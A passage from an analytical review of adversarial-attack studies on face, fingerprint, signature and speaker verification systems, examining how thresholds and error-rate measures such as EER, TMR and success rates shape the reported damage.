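| Impersonation: SI-FGSM | 6.10% / 4.48% | 10.86% / 12.45% | 47.08% / 41.15% |

The two measures rank the attacks on Team-Roma differently. Bit noise caused more rejections than the grid, but the grid produced the higher EER.

Tremoço and colleagues do not state the threshold behind the success rates, but it appears to be the one that gives the EER on clean data. At that threshold, an impersonation attack that raises the EER must have a success rate at least as high as the new EER, because a tester would have to tighten the threshold to reach the new EER, and tightening it lowers the attack's acceptance rate. The same is true of evasion, except that the tester would have to loosen the threshold. An attack that lowers the EER must have a success rate no higher than the new EER. All 24 results for the four submissions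 fit this pattern, including the two where the EER fell.

If this inference is right, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed at a rate equal to the clean EER. SaeidUCC's matcher accepted 47.08% of SI-FGSM impersonation attempts, but it would have accepted about 39% of ordinary impostors at the same threshold. Against Gradient Ascent, the same attack succeeded 10.86% of the time, less than the 12.90% expected without an attack. Bit noise did have a large effect on Team-Roma, raising its FNMR from about 4% to 81.75%.

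The competition ranked matchers by a robustness score, (1 − EER) × (1 − success rate). A matcher's accuracy without an attack affects both factors. If an attack had no effect, Team-Roma would score 0.92 and SaeidUCC 0.37, so a low score may reflect a weak matcher more than a damaging attack.

Pooling the attacks makes the results harder to interpret. Team-Roma's overall EER was 25.93%, higher than its EER under any single attack. This can happen because pooling compares genuine pairs whose similarity scores were lowered by evasion with impostor pairs whose scores were raised by impersonation, which none of the separate tests does. The test set had 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks, but the paper doesn't explain how the overall EER was calculated from them. Readers can't reconstruct it from the separate EERs, because each describes only one point on its own ROC curve.

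A pooled AUC can also hide a weakness. In a separate track for detecting manipulated images, Team-Roma's detector had an AUC of 0.9888 overall but only 0.7730 against the grid.

### Face benchmarks with fixed thresholds

Other face studies fix the threshold and report how often an attack crosses it. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of this kind from a group at Tsinghua University, tested 15 ordinary face networks, nine defended models and two commercial services. For each network, the group set the threshold that gave the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), then attacked genuine and impostor pairs at that threshold.

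They also searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the decision on each pair, and reported the median. Half the attacks succeed within this budget, so the median gives one point on the curve of success rate against budget. They measured perturbations as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The table gives medians for an attacker who has full access to the network and uses the strongest of the attacks, an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner.

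| Network | Accuracy on LFW | Median change for evasion | Median change for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A typical change of less than one brightness level was enough to defeat every network on half the pairs. Ordinary accuracy predicted robustness poorly. ShuffleNetV1 and Softmax-IR differed by only 0.1 percentage points in accuracy, but impersonation required a change nearly twice as large against Softmax-IR.

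Yang and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than its loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Their medians support this for evasion but not for impersonation. The impersonation median ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 among networks with the same architecture but different loss functions, and from 0.39 to 0.55 among networks with the same loss function but different architectures.

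The best defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training data. It raised the medians to roughly 2, but the resulting models were only 85% to 91% accurate, so a larger median isn't an improvement for every operator. The median also doesn't describe the most vulnerable pairs, which matter most if an attacker can choose the target.

Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, trained a network to generate perturbations that fool FaceNet, then tested the same perturbations on four other matchers. They set each matcher's threshold for a false match rate of 0.1% on all pairs in LFW. Under the evasion attack, FaceNet rejected 99.67% of genuine pairs, and the other matchers rejected between 60.71% and 97.22%. Impersonation succeeded about 20% to 24% of the time against all five. ArcFace, for example, accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors but 24.30% of attackers.

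The before-and-after comparison is less complete for evasion because the paper does not report the matchers' FNMR on the same pairs without an attack. Any pair that scores below the threshold counts as a successful attack, including pairs that would have failed to match anyway.

The evasion rates come from 484,514 comparisons among 9,614 photographs of 1,680 people. If everyone had the same number of photographs, comparing each person's images with one another in both directions would give only about 45,000 comparisons. A few people with many photographs probably supplied most of the total, so the evasion rates depend heavily on how well the attack worked on those people.

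The paper also shows that whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the threshold. Its illustrations use a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace and its experiments use 0.28, but it describes both as giving an FMR of 0.1%. One illustration shows a warped photograph with a similarity score of 0.33 as a successful evasion, although the photograph would match at the threshold used in the experiments.

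### Fingerprints with displaced ridges

Deb and colleagues also attacked fingerprint matchers. Their method moves a fingerprint's minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, then warps the whole image slightly. The attacker does not need access to a matcher. They tested the attack on two commercial matchers, VeriFinger and Innovatrics, and a neural network called DeepPrint. The table gives the TMR at an FMR of 0.01% before and after the attack.

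| Matcher | NIST SD4 (2,000 genuine pairs) | NIST SD14 (27,000 genuine pairs) | FVC2004 DB1 A (1,369 genuine pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger | 99.05% → 56.25% | 99.42% → 37.67% | 94.89% → 22.31% |
| Innovatrics | 97.00% → 41.35% | 98.24% → 25.69% | 94.15% → 5.52% |
| DeepPrint | 94.55% → 46.35% | 96.52% → 69.42% | 75.36% → 20.62% |

The ranking of the fingerprint matchers under attack depends on the dataset. VeriFinger kept the highest true match rate (TMR) on SD4 and FVC2004, while DeepPrint did much better than the others on SD14.

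On SD4, the attack lowered the mean of 2,000 genuine scores from 183.87 to 55.55 and changed the mean of 20,000 impostor scores by only 0.53. The researchers plot score distributions for all three matchers without specifying which one these means describe. It was probably VeriFinger, because its threshold is 48 on a similar scale, and a mean just above that fits its TMR of 56.25% after the attack.

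This result is one of the easiest to interpret because the attack lowered genuine scores and left impostor scores almost unchanged. A vertical comparison at a fixed FMR therefore uses the same threshold before and after the attack. In a separate breakdown by fingerprint type, the FMR at threshold 48 was 0% both before and after the attack. If that breakdown used the same 20,000 impostor pairs, the true FMR after the attack is unlikely to exceed 0.015%.

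The mean scores alone do not determine the whole ROC curve. If VeriFinger's genuine scores were normally distributed, the TMRs would imply standard deviations of about 58 before the attack and 48 after it, and a drop in the mean of roughly 2.4 standard deviations. The AUC and EER would still be unknown because they also depend on the spread of the impostor scores.

Deb and colleagues also tested four older attacks, all computed on DeepPrint. One of these, DeepFool, cut DeepPrint's TMR on SD4 from 94.55% to 30.40%, but VeriFinger's only from 99.05% to 95.00%. They concluded that the commercial matchers are more robust to such attacks, and suggested that DeepPrint depends too much on fingerprint texture. But the attacker had full access to DeepPrint and none to the commercial matchers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the matcher's design from that of the attacker's knowledge.

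Some of the published percentages may also contain errors. VeriFinger's TMRs under the four older attacks are identical on SD4 and SD14, which is very unlikely for datasets of 2,000 and 27,000 pairs. On SD4, the breakdown by fingerprint type implies a TMR of 57.45% under the new attack, not the published 56.25%. Neither problem is large enough to cast doubt on the main result for SD4.

### Signatures selected because the system had judged them correctly

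In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) attacked systems that verify scanned signatures. The systems had a separate classifier for each person, trained on five of that person's genuine signatures and on signatures from other people. The classifiers used image features from either the neural network SigNet or the hand-designed texture method CLBP.

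The researchers used one threshold for everyone, set at the EER before the attack. The EER was about 5% to 12% with SigNet, depending on the dataset and classifier, and about 20% to 28% with CLBP. These figures are for skilled forgeries, in which someone deliberately imitates the victim's signature.

For each person, the attacks targeted one genuine signature, one skilled forgery and one ordinary signature by someone else. The table gives the success rates against SigNet with a linear classifier when the attacker knew everything about the system.

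| Attack method | Genuine signature rejected | Someone else's signature accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 99.42% | 1.15% | 28.90% |
| Carlini and Wagner's repeated gradient steps | 100% | 96.55% | 99.42% |
| Random search guided by the score | 98.83% | 0% | 2.31% |
| Search using only the system's decisions | 100% | 0% | 3.47% |

Carlini and Wagner's method, starting from ordinary signatures, defeated the system almost every time. A researcher who tried only the one-step attack, with the same access and the same kind of starting image, would have thought the system resisted impersonation.

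The researchers chose only signatures that all four combinations of features and classifier had judged correctly, so the attack caused every error that followed. This makes the success rate easy to interpret but leaves out the people whom the system already misjudged. The attacked signatures may also be unusually easy to verify, because even the weak CLBP systems had judged them correctly. The success rates therefore do not measure the FNMR or FMR that an attack would cause among all users.

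The exact percentages imply that the researchers attacked 171 genuine signatures, 174 ordinary signatures by other people and 173 skilled forgeries. With 171 successes in 171 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 98%, even if the attempts were independent.

One result probably exaggerates the practical danger. Against CLBP with a non-linear classifier, the decision-based search made every genuine signature fail with an average change of about one billionth of a brightness level. Hafemann and colleagues did not round the attacked images to whole brightness levels. Saving an image in an ordinary file does round them, which would erase a change that small. The SigNet attacks typically changed images by between 1 and 7 brightness levels, so rounding is less likely to affect them.

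Success rates at one threshold also cannot show how the ROC curve moved. The random search stopped as soon as a score crossed the threshold, and the decision-based search looked for images as close as possible to the original, so their scores would tend to lie just past the threshold, like those of attack A in the numerical model.

### Passwords, cloned voices and moving thresholds

Research on voices uses both fixed thresholds and EERs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System* (Interspeech 2025), Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues attacked a system that checks both the speaker's voice and a spoken password. The system used WavLM, a pretrained speech network, and the test covered 62 speakers and ten passwords.

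The attacker had full access to the system and had some recordings of the victim, but none of the victim saying the password. He computed faint noise that made his own audio resemble those recordings, hoping the altered audio would also match the victim saying the password. The table gives the results for three kinds of audio.

| Audio before adding noise | EER without an attack | Attack acceptance rate | Speech-to-noise ratio |
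|---|---|---|---|
| Victim saying the wrong words | 2.22% | 64.28% | 30.30 dB |
| Someone else saying the password | 0.46% | 60.52% | 35.01 dB |
| Someone else saying the wrong words | 0.18% | 42.12% | 32.37 dB |

At 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise. The attack was clearly effective, but the before-and-after comparison is incomplete. Sankala and colleagues fixed a threshold without publishing its value or the acceptance rates for unaltered audio at it. The three EERs also come from separate tests, each with its own threshold, so the increase from 0.46% to 60.52% is a like-for-like comparison only if the deployed threshold was the EER threshold for that row.

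The percentages are averages over 620 combinations of speaker and password, with one attacked recording for each. The researchers compared each attacked recording with several genuine recordings of the password, but the extra comparisons add little independent evidence about how often new attacks would succeed. Among the passwords, "Okay Google" was relatively resistant to attack, while a longer sentence about birthday parties was highly vulnerable.

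Sankala and colleagues argue that many earlier attacks on voice verification were unrealistic because they assumed the attacker had the victim's enrolment recording, which he could simply play back. The objection is fair for a system that would accept a replay. If the system detects replays or recognises an exact copy of the enrolment file, the attacker may still have a reason to disguise his own speech.

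In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues studied an attacker who already has synthetic or converted speech that imitates the victim. The attacker passes this speech through a filter, also called Malacopula, that moves its embedding closer to the victim's. They trained a separate filter for each speaker and type of fake, using one speaker verifier (CAM++) for training, a second (ECAPA) to select the best filters, and a third (ERes2Net) for testing. The speech came from 13 types of fake in ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark.

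The study compared ordinary fakes with filtered ones, so the "before" condition is already an attack. The researchers calculated an EER from genuine recordings and fakes in each condition. Filtering raised it for all three verifiers, most for CAM++. They published the values in bar charts but did not state them in the text. The filter was less useful on types of fake that already fooled the verifiers.

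A rise in this spoof EER is good evidence that the filtered speech was harder to separate from genuine speech, but it doesn't show how much of that speech a deployed system would accept. If the spoof EER is higher than the ordinary EER, a system set at its ordinary EER threshold accepts a share of fakes at least as large as the spoof EER, by the argument used for the face competition. This lower limit doesn't apply at the stricter threshold a secure system would normally use.

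Malacopula also made the fake speech easier to detect. Estimated speech quality fell from about 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a scale where higher is better. The spoof detector AASIST separated most filtered fakes from genuine speech more accurately than it did unfiltered ones. A system with such a detector might therefore accept fewer fakes after filtering, even though the speaker verifier alone became more vulnerable. Todisco and colleagues caution that background noise outside the laboratory could make detection harder.

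An earlier filter from the same line of work targeted the detector instead. *Malafide* (2023) measured the filter's effect on systems that combined a detector's score with a speaker verifier's. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the combined system's EER rose to 11.2%, 7.0% or 1.6%, depending on which of three detectors it used. Longer filters distorted the speech so much that it no longer fooled the speaker verifier. An attacker who tested filters only against the detector could therefore choose one that fails against the complete system.

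*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition of the ASVspoof challenge to include adversarial attacks. Contributors created the fakes and tested them on substitute detectors beforehand. The attacks significantly compromised the baseline systems, but the submitted systems did substantially better. This edition also used crowdsourced recordings from far more speakers than earlier editions did, so a difference in error rates between editions could come from the speakers, the recording conditions or the attacks.

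### Whether evasion is easier than impersonation

Several of these studies conclude that evasion is easier than impersonation. Deb and colleagues found that evasion succeeded much more often than impersonation against every face matcher. In the signature study, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 1.35 brightness levels to make SigNet with a linear classifier reject a genuine signature, 3.19 to make it accept a skilled forgery, and 6.07 to make it accept someone else's ordinary signature.

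The threshold can produce part of this difference. Suppose an attacker in the numerical model can move any score by 1. At the deployed threshold of 3.09, the system rejects 53.6% of genuine users under an evasion attack but accepts only 1.8% of impostors under an impersonation attack. At the EER threshold of 2, both attacks succeed 15.9% of the time. A study that uses a strict threshold will therefore tend to find evasion easier, even if the attacker can move both kinds of score equally far.

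Hafemann and colleagues set the threshold at the equal error rate (EER), so a strict threshold is a less likely explanation for their result, at least for skilled forgeries. Ordinary signatures by other people probably scored further below the threshold before the attack.

By contrast, the face benchmark by Yang and colleagues found a smaller median change for impersonation than for evasion in 14 of 15 networks when the attacker had full access to the network. FaceNet was the exception. The paper nevertheless describes impersonation as generally harder. ArcFace's threshold in the test was a cosine similarity of about 0.28, while photographs of strangers often have a similarity near 0. If most genuine pairs score above 0.57, their scores must fall further to reach the threshold than impostor scores must rise.

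The attacker's knowledge of the matcher probably matters too. An attacker without access to it can evade recognition by moving his embedding almost anywhere else, but to impersonate someone he has to move it towards that person's. Tremoço and colleagues, whose attacker had no access, found evasion more damaging overall, but they used the grid and bit noise only for evasion. They used the two gradient attacks for both purposes, and with those, evasion was more effective against three of the four matchers but less effective against SaeidUCC's.

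### Comparing reports across traits

Differences in reporting can make the same damage look larger or smaller. In the numerical model, an attack that raises impostor scores by 2 succeeds 13.8% of the time if the threshold is set for an FMR of 0.1%, as it was in the AdvBiom face tests. At the EER threshold, which the signature study used, the same attack succeeds 50% of the time. A voice researcher might instead recompute the EER under attack and report 15.9%. If these numbers came from papers on three different traits, a reader might wrongly conclude that one trait was far more vulnerable.

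The studies show that large losses can occur on their test data. Sampling error cannot explain the fall in VeriFinger's TMR from 99.05% to 56.25% on 2,000 genuine pairs, or ArcFace's acceptance of 24.30% of impersonation attempts at a threshold meant to admit 0.1% of impostors. It is less certain how well the results apply to other people, because the speech experiment had only 62 speakers and the signature experiment attacked fewer than 180 people.

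Goswami and colleagues' TMRs do not show the FMR at the original threshold, and the EERs for Malacopula do not show how many fakes a deployed verifier would accept. The success rates from the other studies do not show how much accuracy an operator could recover by changing the threshold. The table gives one main result from each experiment.

| Study | Matcher and data | Samples attacked | Attacker's knowledge and budget | Was the threshold fixed? | Before and after |
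|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goswami and colleagues | VGG-Face; PaSC, 293 people | Random half of all photographs | No access; bit noise | No, recomputed for an FMR of 1% | TMR 54.3% → 1.3% |
| Tremoço and colleagues | Team-Roma's face matcher; 11,000 genuine pairs | Genuine pairs | No access; bit noise, amount undisclosed | Probably, at the clean EER | FNMR about 4% → 81.75%; EER 4.11% → 22.89% |
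| Yang and colleagues | ArcFace; LFW | Genuine and impostor pairs | Full access; smallest change that works | Yes, at the best accuracy | 99.5% accuracy before; half of pairs fail at a change of 0.79 (evasion) or 0.64 (impersonation) |
| Deb and colleagues, faces | ArcFace; LFW, 1,680 people | Impostor pairs | Substitute network; small perturbation | Yes, at an FMR of 0.1% | Acceptance 0.1% → 24.30% |
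| Deb and colleagues, fingerprints | VeriFinger; NIST SD4, 2,000 genuine pairs | Genuine pairs | No access; displaced minutiae and warping | Yes, at an FMR of 0.01% | TMR 99.05% → 56.25% |
| Hafemann and colleagues | SigNet with a linear classifier; four datasets | Genuine signatures judged correctly beforehand | Full access; average change of 1.35 levels | Yes, at the clean EER | Rejections 0% (by selection) → 100% |
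| Sankala and colleagues | WavLM-based system; RedDots, 62 speakers | Other people saying the password | Full access; noise 35 dB below speech | Yes, but value not given | EER 0.46% before; 60.52% of attacks accepted |
| Todisco and colleagues | ERes2Net; ASVspoof 2019, 13 types of fake | Synthetic and converted speech | Substitute verifiers; one filter per speaker and type of fake | No, EER recomputed | Spoof EER rises; values only in charts |
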